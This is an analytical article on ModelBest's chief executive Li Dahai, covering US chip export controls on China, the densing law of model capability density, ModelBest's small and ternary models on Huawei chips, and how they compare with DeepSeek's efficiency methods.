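# Li Dahai on China–US AI competition, limited computing power and DeepSeek

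## Li Dahai, ModelBest and China's shortage of AI chips

Li Dahai is the chief executive of ModelBest, a Beijing company that builds small language models to run on phones, cars and robots. Li argues that when chips and money are short, a developer gains more from making models efficient than from making them large, and that China can lead in AI that runs inside physical devices. China is short of advanced AI chips. The United States has restricted sales of these chips and of chipmaking equipment to China since October 2022, and it tightened the controls again in November 2026.

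### From search engines to small models

Li worked in search before moving into AI. According to Zhihu's *Corporate Information*, he studied mathematics at Beijing University of Chemical Technology and then at Peking University, and worked as a search engineer at Google China from 2007, then at YunYun, a search start-up, and Wandoujia, an app store. In December 2015 he joined Zhihu, a question-and-answer site often compared to Quora, and he was its chief technology officer from May 2018 to June 2024.

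ModelBest grew out of Tsinghua University's natural language processing laboratory in August 2022, with the researcher Liu Zhiyuan as a co-founder. The laboratory's news page, Tsinghua NLP's *首批* ("First batch"), lists ModelBest as a company that the group incubated and the laboratory's graduates founded. Li joined the board in March 2023 and became chief executive that June. The Chinese press usually calls him a co-founder too, using the term loosely, since he joined seven months after the company started.

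Zhihu was an early investor in ModelBest, putting in money in April 2023. For a year Li was both Zhihu's technology chief and ModelBest's CEO. *Model Best’s CEO Quits as Tech Chief at Quora-Like Zhihu* (Dou, 2024) reported that he gave up the Zhihu post in June 2024 to work on ModelBest. He kept his seat on Zhihu's board, and the company's annual report of April 2026 still lists him as a non-executive director.

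The company Li joined was trying to build large models, like nearly every other Chinese AI start-up that year. In April 2023 Zhihu and ModelBest launched Zhihaitu AI, a Chinese-language model first used to summarise the answers to Zhihu's trending questions. According to *知乎发布“知海图AI”中文大模型* (Li Wenyao, 2023), ModelBest's then technology chief, Zeng Guoyang, told the launch audience that the model matched GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, on this task. The company ran that test itself, and it covered only this narrow task. A month later the two companies presented Luca, which *Zhihu raises curtain on large language model Luca* (Fan, 2023) described as a potential rival to ChatGPT.

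ModelBest then changed course. In February 2024 it released the first MiniCPM, a model of roughly two billion parameters, when leading models had hundreds of billions. MiniCPM became a family of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. In June 2024 it emerged that a student team at Stanford had copied the code of MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5 for its own project, an early sign that outsiders thought well of the models. Two of the students apologised. Li said he deeply regretted the plagiarism, but he also took it as a kind of recognition.

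The timing doesn't settle whether the export controls caused ModelBest's turn to small models. The company was founded only two months before the controls began and has never had free access to the best chips. But a start-up that could not outspend Alibaba or Tencent had reason enough to build small models even if Nvidia had been free to sell it any chip.

### What an edge model is

If a passenger in a long tunnel tells her car that she feels carsick, an assistant running in a data centre cannot respond, because the tunnel blocks the mobile network. An edge model runs on the user's own device, so the car's computer can interpret the request itself and open a window. ModelBest demonstrated something close to this at the Beijing motor show in April 2026 with a cockpit system named SuperMate, which Li Wenyao (2026) covered in *2026北京国际车展* for the Chinese news site Huanqiu.

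Whether the car can do this depends largely on the model's size, usually measured by its number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it. At the show, Li Dahai spoke of models with eight billion parameters. Such a model's parameters take up 16 gigabytes of memory at two bytes each, or 4 gigabytes when compressed to half a byte each. A model with a trillion parameters would need 500 gigabytes even after the same compression, which is more memory than any ordinary car has.

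Any such model needs two kinds of computation. Training compute is the total calculation that goes into building the model, which the developer does once, in a data centre, long before the passenger gets into the car. Inference compute is the calculation each use takes, which the car has to do every time she speaks. As a rule of thumb, training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for every token (a word or piece of a word) of training text, and inference takes about two per parameter for every token the model reads or writes. An eight-billion-parameter model therefore needs some 16 billion operations per token in use, which a modern chip can do easily.

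Running models on edge devices such as cars shifts the computing to hardware that customers have already bought. ModelBest can therefore serve a million cars without renting enough data-centre chips to run its models for all of them, but it still needs the same kind of machines as everybody else to train those models.

### What the controls restrict

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency in charge of export controls, issued rules in October 2022 that cut China off from Nvidia's A100 and H100, then the standard chips for training large models, and from much of the equipment for making advanced chips at home. Chinese commentators date the start of the US campaign earlier. Guancha's *The Evolution of U.S. Technology Policy toward China* (2026) traces it to the first Trump administration's blacklisting of Huawei.

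Nvidia then designed slower variants of its chips for the Chinese market, and in October 2023 BIS revised the limits to cover them. Nvidia responded with the weaker H20. In December 2024 BIS extended the controls to high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory used beside AI processors. A month later the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme, which the Trump administration declined to enforce from May 2025. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), sees a clear long-term trend towards tighter limits, "albeit in fits and starts".

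The measure used since 2023 is total processing performance, which is a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. The main threshold is 4,800, and an H100 scores about 15,800. The in-car computer that ModelBest developed with Intel delivers up to 180 trillion operations per second, which at eight-bit precision gives a score of 1,440. This is the sort of hardware Li wants to build on, and it is well below the threshold.

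### The H200 and the missing shipments

President Trump said in 2025 that approved Chinese customers could buy the H200, a stronger relative of the H100. In January 2026, the US began reviewing applications case by case, and it cleared ten Chinese companies. By then the obstacle was China's government, which wanted its companies to buy Chinese chips.

In early July 2026 Beijing was reportedly ready to allow limited purchases of Nvidia's H200 chips to "temporarily ease the training bottleneck" (Feng, 2026, *Game-changer?*). Days later the US commerce official Jeffrey Kessler told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had reached the mainland or Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). The first deliveries under Chinese import licences went to ByteDance and Tencent in August, but most of each company's allowance of up to 100,000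 chips had to stay outside the mainland, according to James (2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*).

On 17 November Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, said the company was "no longer shipping" licensed chips of the H200's generation to China, and gave no reason. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of these products to China in the quarter to 25 October, while some 600,000 H200s sat in Hong Kong waiting for Beijing's approval. If the sales figure covered the whole stockpile, each chip would have cost $4,000, a small fraction of the real price. So either Nvidia booked most of those chips elsewhere or the count is too high.

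Several large internet companies had each received about 10,000 H200s, which suggests that tens of thousands of the chips are in use in mainland China under this arrangement.

### Closing the rental route

Until November 2026, a Chinese company that could not import Nvidia's best chips could rent them in countries such as Malaysia, because the export controls covered shipping chips but not using them remotely. In mid-November, BIS (2026) announced a rule that extended the controls to remote use, and it took effect on the 19th.

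Under the new rule, a supplier needs a licence if it knows its chips will go into a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China. "Significant" means a combined score above 12 million on the performance scale, or about 760 H100s, and linked data centres count as one. Operators that already serve Chinese customers above that level have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence. Chip sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need licences too, unless the buyer is US-owned. The US government considers the risk of diversion there "higher-than-normal", ABC News reported in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026).

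A less-noticed part of the rule matters more for Li's case. Contract chipmakers must presume that certain advanced chips from unapproved designers are data-centre chips, and BIS has now left them fewer ways to show otherwise, depending on where the designer or its parent is based. A Chinese company that designs an advanced processor for cars or phones could be subject to that presumption, so the controls could still affect edge hardware even though it is under the performance threshold.

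Overseas data centres supply roughly 30% of the computing power Chinese firms have for AI, according to an analyst's estimate reported in *Jensen Huang is back, but China’s AI chip crunch is far from over* (Kok, Yew and Ng, 2026). Before the BIS rule, the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, expected this overseas capacity to grow from the equivalent of one million H100s at the end of 2026 to 2.8 million a year later. If BIS enforces the rule, much of the damage will therefore be to growth that Chinese companies were counting on.

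Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told investors that the US rule "sets everyone back in China" and would probably delay the next versions of its models, according to ABC News' *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout* (2026). Alibaba may scale back its long-term target for data centres. Bankers have paused work on a $480 million loan for Nvidia chips at a Malaysian site that would serve ByteDance. The paused loan is stronger evidence of harm than the companies' statements, since companies that want a rule softened have a reason to exaggerate its effects.

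Chinese chips can't fill the gap quickly. Nvidia had 55% of China's AI chip market in 2025. SMIC, the country's leading chipmaker, is running at 98% of capacity, and Kok and colleagues cite waits of more than a year for the latest chips, even for DeepSeek, the prominent Chinese lab whose cheap and capable models startled the industry in early 2025. The experts in Deccan Chronicle's *US Chip Curbs Threaten to Derail China’s AI Labs* (2026) expect the curbs to hurt in the short term but later speed up domestic chipmaking. Investors also expect domestic chipmaking to grow. Yicai Global's *Chinese AI Chip Stocks Rally as US Export Curbs Spur Demand* (2026) reported that shares across the Chinese AI chip supply chain had surged by 1 December, but higher share prices don't give labs more chips for training models this winter.

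Benjamin Ho, a strategist at Maybank, expects the giants with their own data centres to cope best with the shortage, and start-ups such as Moonshot AI and MiniMax to suffer most, because they would have to rent from their rivals. ModelBest, also a start-up, needs less computing power than those two because its customers' devices handle the inference, but it has to compete for the same computing power when it trains a model.

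Others share Li's view that scarcity leads to efficiency. By February 2025, the Shanghai publisher Xinmin (2025) was writing that the chip ban had pushed Chinese companies from accumulating computing power to using what they had more efficiently. Li, who has a product to sell, makes a more specific version of the argument.

### Where Li has made the case

Li's public record is fairly thin for the head of a well-known company. The main statements with a date and an occasion are these:

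- **April and May 2023:** remarks at the launches of Zhihaitu AI and Luca, as Zhihu's chief technology officer.
- **June 2024:** the response to the Stanford plagiarism case.
- **Mid-2024:** public talks as ModelBest's chief executive.
- **April 2026:** interviews at the Beijing motor show.
- **2026:** an appearance at the Zhiyuan Conference, the annual meeting of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence.
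- **August 2026:** a letter to ModelBest's staff.

The 2023 launches were part of the large-model period, so the case for small models is based on the 2024 talks and the three occasions in 2026.

Statements by Li's colleagues are often attributed to him or to the company. At the motor show, for example, the headline claim that China's smart cockpits and driving systems are about two years ahead of foreign ones came from Lei Shengtao, ModelBest's chief operating officer, in the same round of interviews. Researchers at ModelBest and Tsinghua, including Liu Zhiyuan, developed the densing law, which holds that the best open models' ability per parameter doubles about every 3.5 months. Li cites it constantly, and most of his argument about efficiency depends on it.

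## Efficiency as the answer to limited computing power

Li's answer to the chip shortage depends on his claim that the ability developers can fit into each parameter is rising fast. A model small enough for a car or a phone should therefore soon do what only a very large model can do today, and a company with few chips can reach that level without outspending anyone.

Li doesn't always give the whole chain. At the motor show in April 2026 he left the chip shortage out and began with density. He told Huanqiu that the "knowledge density" of large models is improving five times faster than Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. At a fixed number of parameters, he said, a model's ability can double every 3.5 months. His letter to ModelBest's staff in August 2026 set the end point: human-level models that run on less than 30 watts,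 roughly what a small laptop draws. (The "five times" works only with the popular version of Moore's law, in which the doubling takes 18 months. With two years it would be nearly seven times.)

Liu Zhiyuan's research group addresses scarcity more directly. Tsinghua University's *Sun Maosong's team proposes "Densing Law"*, an account of the group's work, describes limited computing power as a major bottleneck for training and using large models, and denser models as the more sustainable path. That argument is about rising costs everywhere, so it also applies to developers in the United States. Li's version also requires that efficiency help the side with fewer chips keep up.

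### How to measure capability density

*Densing Law of LLMs* (Xiao, Cai and colleagues, 2024) introduced the densing law. *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the paper as a cover article in November 2025. Five of the preprint's ten authors worked at ModelBest, but Li is not an author.

Their starting point is a ratio. A model's capability density is its effective size divided by its actual size:

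ρ = N̂ / N

N is the number of parameters in the model, and N̂ is the number a reference model would need to get the same test scores. A model with 4 billion parameters that scores as well as a 12-billion-parameter reference model has a density of 3, which is about the paper's estimate for ModelBest's own MiniCPM-3-4B. The estimate for Meta's Llama-1, released in February 2023, was below 0.1.

The hard part is finding N̂, because nobody has trained a reference model at every possible size. Xiao and colleagues trained six small ones, from 5 million to 828 million parameters, on the same text as MiniCPM-3-4B. They then measured each model's loss, meaning how badly it predicted the correct worked answers to the test questions, and fitted a curve:

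L = aN^(−α) + bD^(−β)

Here L is the loss, D is the number of tokens of training text, and a, b, α and β are fitted constants. Loss falls as either the model or its training text grows. Models this small score little better than guesswork on real tests, so the authors fitted a second curve, from loss to test score, on larger and better-trained models. This curve is S-shaped, flattening near the level of guesswork and again near the top score. With D fixed at one trillion tokens, the two curves can be used in reverse to convert any test score into an effective model size.

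The scores came from five benchmarks: MMLU (exam questions across many subjects), BBH (logic puzzles), MATH, and the programming tests HumanEval and MBPP. The preprint covered 29 open models and the journal version 51, released between February 2023 and April 2025. For each date the authors took the highest density anyone had reached so far, and fitted a straight line to its logarithm:

ln(ρ_max) = At + B

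The preprint's A was about 0.007, with t measured in days. Dividing the natural logarithm of 2 by 0.007 gives 99 days, or 3.3 months. The journal version gives 3.5 months.

Suppose a model with 8 billion parameters is the densest of its day. If density doubles every 3.5 months, a new model should match its scores with 4 billion parameters after 3.5 months, 2 billion after seven, and about 0.75 billion after a year. The authors cite a real case close to this, in which ModelBest's first MiniCPM, with 2.4 billion parameters, matched or beat the French company Mistral's 7-billion-parameter model on these tests about four months after Mistral released it.

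The line fits the preprint's data well, with an R² of about 0.93 (1 would be perfect), but this is weaker evidence than it looks because a running record can only go up. The density estimates also extrapolate far beyond the reference models. A density of 3 for Google's Gemma-2-9B means an effective size of about 27 billion parameters, over thirty times the largest reference model, and the trillion tokens are about twenty times the most text any reference model was trained on. In the preprint's own check, the second curve, fitted on models below 4 billion parameters, predicted the scores of two much larger models, but the first curve had no such test.

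### A doubling time that keeps moving

ModelBest changed its figure for the doubling time from eight months to 3.3, and then to 3.5. The second change was small and came with the larger sample. The first was much larger. Over two years, models become 8 times denser if density doubles every eight months, and about 116 times denser if it doubles every 3.5 months.

Xiao and colleagues warn that the rate depends on the choice of benchmarks and reference models. It also depends on the period. Using MMLU alone, they found that density grew about 50% faster after ChatGPT's release than before it, which they attribute to the investment that followed and the spread of good open models. They expect the trend to last because they expect the investment to continue. The 3.5-month figure therefore reflects how fast a well-funded worldwide industry was improving in those two years, and it could rise if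 investment fell for a few years. Moore's law also depended on continued investment and lasted for decades, so this dependence is no reason to expect the trend to stop soon, but Li's 30-watt target needs it to continue for a good while.

### Half the size is not twice the ability

Li's wording at the motor show goes further than the research. The law describes how many parameters a model needs to get the same scores. If that number halves, a new 8-billion-parameter model should score like an older one with 16 billion. But a 16-billion-parameter model is not twice as able as one with 8 billion.

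ModelBest's own models show how large the difference is. OpenBMB, the open-source community through which ModelBest and Tsinghua release their models, reports on its *BitCPM-CANN-3B* page that the MiniCPM4 family averages 57.7 points over 11 benchmarks at half a billion parameters and 81.3 at 8 billion. Each of the four doublings in size therefore added about six points on average. Gaining six points every 3.5 months would still be very fast progress, but far short of doubling.

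A cruder measure shows a similar trend. Hugging Face's *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* tracked the best open model that a MacBook Pro could run. Its score on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a composite of many tests, rose from 10 to 47 in 24 months, an average of one doubling every 10.7 months. The comparison fixes the type of laptop rather than the parameter count, so it doesn't test the densing law directly, but it is closer to what a customer would notice.

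Li's boldest example is MiniCPM5-1B, a model with about one billion parameters, which he says scores close to the 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o on one index. An index combines many tests, so two models with different strengths can get the same total. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, fitted a single ability score to each of 179 models and found that it predicted most results well, but not all. For example, some of Anthropic's Claude models did better than their score implied on a coding test and worse on a test involving images. The MiniCPM5-1B result is good evidence that a tiny model can now do the kinds of task in that index about as well as a leading model could two years earlier, but it can't establish that the two are equally useful, least of all on tasks the index leaves out.

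Remembering facts is the clearest example of where small models don't catch up with larger ones. Bojie Li (2026) argues in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* that better training can pack skills such as reasoning into fewer parameters, but that a model has to store facts, such as the year a particular university opened, because it can't work them out. Earlier research he cites puts the storage limit at roughly 2 to 4 bits per parameter, so a one-billion-parameter model could hold at most about half a gigabyte of facts, however well it is trained.

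He tested this with 1,400 questions of increasing obscurity. If the densing law held for facts, accuracy among models of the same size should have risen by about 0.0129 a month on his scale. Across 100 open-weight models, it rose by 0.0013 a month, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

Two critics who sign as Benjamin and Lawrence reran an earlier version of the work and flagged 131 of the questions as ambiguous or wrong. They also found that the code scored small models more generously than the paper described. Their corrections cut the paper's best-known estimate, the size of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, from 9.7 trillion parameters to about 1.5 trillion. But the finding that matters here, that newer open models recall obscure facts no better than older ones of the same size, held up in every check they ran. Benjamin and Lawrence don't think this refutes the densing law in general,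 because they don't think the law was ever about factual recall, and they accept that models of a given size have improved a lot on tests like MMLU. Their reading of the evidence seems right to me, but it makes Li Dahai's phrase "knowledge density" seem a poor choice, since models of a given size haven't come to hold more factual knowledge.

ModelBest's plans partly allow for this. Li told Huanqiu that edge and cloud models should work together, with the model in the car handling whatever is urgent or private and the cloud looking up things like restaurants and weather. A model that can look up facts doesn't need to store as many, but in a tunnel with no connection it can use only the ones it has stored.

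The scores may also be inflated. Test questions, or material very like them, can get into a model's training text and raise its score without making it more able. Xiao and colleagues left out models with later fine-tuning for this reason, but they concede that many developers now mix similar material into the main training run. They also preferred the scores that developers had reported for their own models. If leakage has grown worse over the years, it accounts for some of the measured rise in density. Nobody has measured how much, and Xiao and colleagues propose using newly written tests to address the problem.

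### What a small model saves

Using fewer parameters does cut inference compute, roughly in proportion. Xiao and colleagues also cite falling prices. A million tokens from a GPT-3.5-level model cost $20 in December 2022, and by August 2024 Google sold a better model's tokens for $0.075 per million. But prices also reflect better serving software, which the authors acknowledge, and competition between sellers.

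The saving shrinks if the small model has to think for longer. Many recent models write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, and a model with a tenth of the parameters that writes ten times as many tokens saves no arithmetic. The authors acknowledge this and suggest that a future version of density should count operations instead of parameters. That measure would be more useful for a car that has to respond within a fraction of a second.

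The argument is weakest on training compute, which is also what the export controls constrain. Xiao and colleagues attribute the rise in density largely to more and better training text. Llama-1 was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens and Llama-3 on 15 trillion. By the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token, training an 8-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens takes about 7 × 10²³ operations, nearly eleven times what the same model would need for 1.4 trillion. A developer who halves the parameters and doubles the text uses the same amount of compute for training, but less each time the model is used.

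Shrinking somebody else's large model isn't an easy way round this. The authors looked at several models made by pruning a larger one (cutting out parts of the network) or distilling it (training a small model on its outputs). All but one were less dense than the originals, probably because the developers hadn't trained them for long enough after the shrinking.

Under the law, small models also go out of date quickly. If a rival can match a model at half the size 3.5 months later, a company whose selling point is density has to keep training new models. Xiao and colleagues sensibly conclude that developers shouldn't spend fortunes on a model with such a short life. The short life also means that ModelBest will always need training chips.

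### Richer labs become more efficient too

Efficiency matters to Li's case largely because rich companies pursue it too. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that better algorithms have driven the recent growth in model capabilities more than bigger training runs have. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, which is less than outsiders had tended to assume.

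Li could fairly cite this as support, since one of the world's leading labs describes efficiency as the main source of progress. But Anthropic has far more computing power than ModelBest, and Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Researchers need chips to run the experiments that lead to better algorithms.

Ho and colleagues, most of them at the research group Epoch AI, estimate that algorithms improve enough each year for developers to reach the same ability with about a sixth of the training compute. Under the densing law, the number of parameters needed for the same ability falls nearly elevenfold a year. If both rates held for the same models, the amount of training text would have to grow by a factor of about 1.8 a year to account for the difference, which fits with what Xiao and colleagues report about data. The two studies used different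 models and tests, so this is only a rough consistency check, but it suggests that the compute needed for training falls more slowly than model size.

Efficiency multiplies the computing power a developer has. If ModelBest and a lab with a hundred times its chips both become six times more efficient, the lab still has a hundred times as much effective computing power. ModelBest narrows the gap only if its methods are better than the lab's and stay better, which is hard for a company that publishes so much of its work.

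Liu answers that density and scale are complementary, and the paper expresses this mathematically. With plenty of data, loss falls with size as L = AN^(−α), and better data, algorithms and architecture raise α, so improving density makes each extra parameter more useful. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks the densing law has made large models pointless, but it does little to address the worry about richer rivals, who can afford more parameters and so gain the most from a higher α.

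Li's argument is stronger for jobs that need only limited capability. A car that already opens the window when a passenger says "I feel sick" gains little from a model that can also prove theorems. Once small models are good enough for such jobs, a rival's larger data centre matters little for them, and the densing law is a reason to expect this to happen early. The argument supports a business in edge models, but it doesn't show that China can match the best American models with fewer chips.

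### BitCPM-CANN

ModelBest's second response to limited computing power is to train on Chinese chips and store each parameter in less memory. It released BitCPM-CANN with Tsinghua and OpenBMB on 25 May 2026, according to traeai's *FaceWall Intelligence Collaborates with Tsinghua University*. BitCPM-CANN is a family of four models trained on Huawei's Ascend processors, and CANN is Huawei's software for those processors.

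An ordinary model stores each parameter as a 16-bit number. In BitCPM-CANN, each parameter can only be −1, 0 or 1, which takes about 1.58 bits, and each group of parameters shares a scaling factor. Rounding a finished model this much would ruin it, so the developers round during training and let the model adapt. According to OpenBMB's *BitCPM-CANN-8B-unquantized*, the system keeps a full-precision copy of every parameter, uses rounded values whenever the model makes a prediction, and then corrects the full-precision copy as if no rounding had happened. ModelBest had already made three-valued models this way in *MiniCPM4* (2025). The new step is doing the whole process on Huawei hardware, which OpenBMB describes as a first for a model of this size.

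OpenBMB compared each model with the ordinary MiniCPM4 of the same size, averaging over 11 benchmarks:

| Parameters | Ordinary MiniCPM4 | BitCPM-CANN | Share of score kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 57.7 | 52.0 | 90.1% |
| 1 billion | 65.3 | 63.4 | 97.1% |
| 3 billion | 74.4 | 72.3 | 97.2% |
| 8 billion | 81.3 | 77.8 | 95.7% |

The averages make the largest model look slightly better than it is. It loses only a point or two on easy common-sense questions, but about six points on logic puzzles and school mathematics and over seven on one of the knowledge tests. The smallest model scores below random guessing on a set of yes-or-no questions.

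In return, OpenBMB reports that the models need about a sixth of the memory when running. The 8-billion-parameter model needs under 3 gigabytes, so the company says it fits on a flagship phone. But compressing a finished model to 4 bits per parameter, the usual practice, already reduces that to 4 gigabytes, so the saving over that method is closer to a third. In *An Empirical Study of openPangu Quantization on Ascend NPUs*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested that kind of compression on Huawei chips and found it practical for a model with 7 billion parameters but clearly harmful for one with 1 billion. BitCPM-CANN may therefore be most useful for small models, since its 1-billion-parameter version kept 97% of its score. Confirming this would require a direct comparison with 4-bit versions of the same models, which OpenBMB's table doesn't include.

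As with density, the savings come when the model is used, not when it is trained. Rounding slowed each Ascend chip from 155 trillion operations per second to 148 trillion. OpenBMB also reports a speed of about 1,340 tokens per second per card for the 8-billion-parameter model on 16 Huawei Ascend 910C cards. At that rate, the 16 cards would need almost 18 months to process a trillion tokens. A thousand cards could do it in about nine days if connecting them caused no loss of speed, so training small models on Chinese hardware is feasible for a company that can get that many.

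## DeepSeek's 2025 releases and China's position against the United States

Li seems to have made no widely reported remark about DeepSeek in 2025, although the company is the usual example of a Chinese lab making up for a shortage of chips with better methods. Liu Zhiyuan has cited its V3 model as a case of rising capability density, but phones and cars can't use much of what makes V3 efficient.

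### What V3 and R1 did

DeepSeek released V3, a sparse mixture-of-experts model, in December 2024. An ordinary model uses every parameter to process every token. Most of V3's layers have 256 small sub-networks, called experts, and a router picks eight of them for each token. One further expert always runs. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only about 37 billion per token, so it needs about 74 billion operations per token instead of the 1.3 trillion that using every parameter would require.

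This design reduces computation but not memory use. The next token may need different experts, so the whole model has to stay loaded, which takes about 671 gigabytes at one byte per parameter. Thousands of users can share that one copy in a data centre, but a phone has only a few gigabytes to spare for its one user. The density in Liu's example therefore depends on which parameter count is used. Dividing by 37 billion gives a density eighteen times higher than dividing by 671 billion. The 37 billion figure matters more for a data centre's speed, while the 671 billion figure matters more for whether a model fits in a car's memory.

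R1 followed on 20 January 2025. DeepSeek built it by training V3 to reason through reinforcement learning, in which a model tries different approaches and a reward strengthens whatever worked. For mathematics and programming, the developers used problems with known solutions and had a program check the answers, so they didn't need people to judge the attempts.

For each problem the model writes a group of answers, and each answer gets a reward r. DeepSeek then compares every answer with its own group:

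A = (r − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

If 4 of 16 answers are right and score 1 while the rest score 0, each right answer gets about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training then makes the right answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely. Comparing answers within a group removes the need for the second large model that an older method uses to estimate how well each attempt is going. In DeepSeek's first experiment, accuracy on a hard American school mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to over 70%, and the model learned to write much longer chains of reasoning. Its text was hard to read and mixed languages, so for R1 itself the developers first trained the model on a small set of readable worked examples.

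DeepSeek also used R1's output to train smaller models. A 32-billion-parameter model from Alibaba's Qwen family, trained on R1's worked answers, scored 72.6% on the same competition. When DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning directly to a Qwen model of that size, it scored 47%. At least in that test, building a very large model first was the better way to get a small one that reasons well. That is awkward for ModelBest, which wants to specialise in small models, unless it can keep learning from other developers' large ones.

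### What the $5.6 million paid for

According to DeepSeek's technical report, training V3 took 2.788 million hours of computing on Nvidia H800 chips, one of the slower variants that Nvidia designed for China. At an assumed rent of $2 an hour, that would cost $5.576 million. The figure covers the main training run, a stage that taught the model to handle longer documents, and a short final round of tuning. DeepSeek stated that it excludes earlier research and trial runs. It also excludes salaries, the cost of owning the chips, and the additional training for R1, which DeepSeek later reported cost about $294,000.

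V3 still took relatively little computing power to train. Meta reported 39.3 million chip-hours for its three Llama 3.1 models, and the largest took about 31 million, eleven times as many as V3. But that saving covers only one successful run. A lab repeating DeepSeek's work from scratch would also have to pay for the experiments DeepSeek used to decide what to run.

Estimates differ on how many chips DeepSeek had for those experiments. ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*, an introduction to a translated interview with DeepSeek's founder Liang Wenfeng, cited the chip analyst Dylan Patel's best guess of more than 50,000 Nvidia Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H100 and H800. But according to minutes of a 2026 investor meeting, Liang said the company had computing power equivalent to about 20,000 Hopper chips, most of it delivered in the previous two months. If the minutes are right, Patel's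 guess was far too high or included chips that DeepSeek couldn't use freely.

In a statement in Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report*, DeepSeek acknowledged that V3 may also have learned indirectly from OpenAI's models, because some of the web pages in its training text contained many answers written by those models. DeepSeek said it had not deliberately added such material in the last phase of the main training run. How much the material helped is unknown, and any lab that trained on recent web pages would have picked up some of it.

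Investors still panicked. Nvidia's shares fell 17% in a day, cutting the company's value by $589 billion. The computer scientist Li Guojie (2025) wrote in *DeepSeek引发的AI发展路径思考* ("Thoughts on AI's development path prompted by DeepSeek") that DeepSeek had ended the superstition that heavy spending on computing power was the only way to develop AI. This is close to Li Dahai's argument, but Li Guojie expected computing power to keep growing "rationally" alongside better algorithms and data.

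### DeepSeek's efficiency and ModelBest's

DeepSeek's later models have stayed large. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) lists V4-Flash, the lighter of DeepSeek's two V4 models, at 304 billion parameters in a 167-gigabyte file. ModelBest's one-billion-parameter MiniCPM5-1B takes up about half a gigabyte on a phone, according to IT Home, a Chinese technology site. V4-Flash's file is more than 300 times as large. Both files use roughly half a byte per parameter, so nearly all of the difference comes from the number of parameters.

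DeepSeek tries to get the most out of each chip in a data centre, and its customers use its models over a network, whereas ModelBest tries to fit a useful model into the customer's own hardware. V3's success is good evidence that a lab with limited chips can build a strong large model, but it is weak evidence on whether a one-billion-parameter model can do a given job in a car.

ModelBest and DeepSeek competed directly in autumn 2026 over software that ModelBest also needs for its own training. FlashMLA is DeepSeek's published code for attention, the step in which a model relates each token to the others. Starting on 30 October, ModelBest livestreamed its automated system ForgeKernel writing a rival version without seeing DeepSeek's code. After 22.5 hours and 42 rounds of changes, ForgeKernel's version was 9.8% faster than FlashMLA, finishing the task in 472 microseconds instead of 518. This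 account comes from *中国人造出了那台“造AI的光刻机”吗？* (2026) ("Have the Chinese built the 'lithography machine' for making AI?"), an admiring contributed article on the technology site 钛媒体 (TMTPost).

That is an impressive result for a company with hundreds of staff, but attention is only part of a model's computation, so a whole model would speed up by less than 9.8%. The system also ran on an Nvidia B200, a chip far above the export threshold. ForgeKernel's results on Huawei chips are more relevant to Li's argument. On 27 October it led Huawei's own ranking for the new Ascend 950DT by 37.1%. Engineers had written little software for that chip so far. Where software is immature, automated tuning could recover a good deal of performance without more chips.

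### Who copies whom

Efficient methods spread quickly, and people sometimes copy them without permission. In May 2024 the student team behind the Stanford project Llama3-V announced a model that could interpret images about as well as OpenAI's best and cost under $500 to train. ModelBest's researchers tested it on the Tsinghua bamboo slips, texts written in an ancient Chinese script more than 2,000 years ago. They had scanned and labelled the characters themselves and never released the data. Llama3-V could still read the characters, and it made the same mistakes as MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5.

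Li pointed to those shared mistakes in his public response and appealed for an open, cooperative and trusting community. He did not threaten to stop publishing ModelBest's models, and the company has kept releasing them. The complaint was about credit, since anyone was free to download the model and build on it.

Reuse with credit is now routine, including among well-funded American companies. In July 2026, 钛媒体's *沿用DeepSeek架构，美国大模型开始抄中国作业* reported that Thinking Machines, the company of former OpenAI technology chief Mira Murati, had based the design of its first model, Inkling, largely on V3. Inkling still trailed the Chinese models Kimi and GLM on several tests and cost more to use, so borrowing the design wasn't enough to catch up with them. But because DeepSeek publishes its methods, as ModelBest does, a national lead in efficiency is no easier to keep than ModelBest's.

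### Liang's account of the gap

At a July 2026 meeting with investors in DeepSeek's latest funding round, Liang said, "The biggest gap between us and the US lies in resources," according to minutes seen by Zhang and cited in *DeepSeek Founder Says China’s Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources*. He attributed every difference in talent, models and applications to computing power. He estimated that DeepSeek was 12 to 18 months behind the leading American companies and had achieved comparable results with about a twentieth of their computing power. DeepSeek wanted to cut the lag to between three and six months.

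Neither Liang nor DeepSeek had confirmed the minutes, and a longer Chinese transcript that circulated as a PDF carries the same warning. In August, 钛媒体's *DeepSeek重启融资，三年市值对齐腾讯？* reported that DeepSeek had earlier paused its fundraising because an internal talk by Liang had leaked. This suggests that such a talk took place, but it doesn't confirm each number. Liang was also asking for money, so he had a reason to stress what more money could buy.

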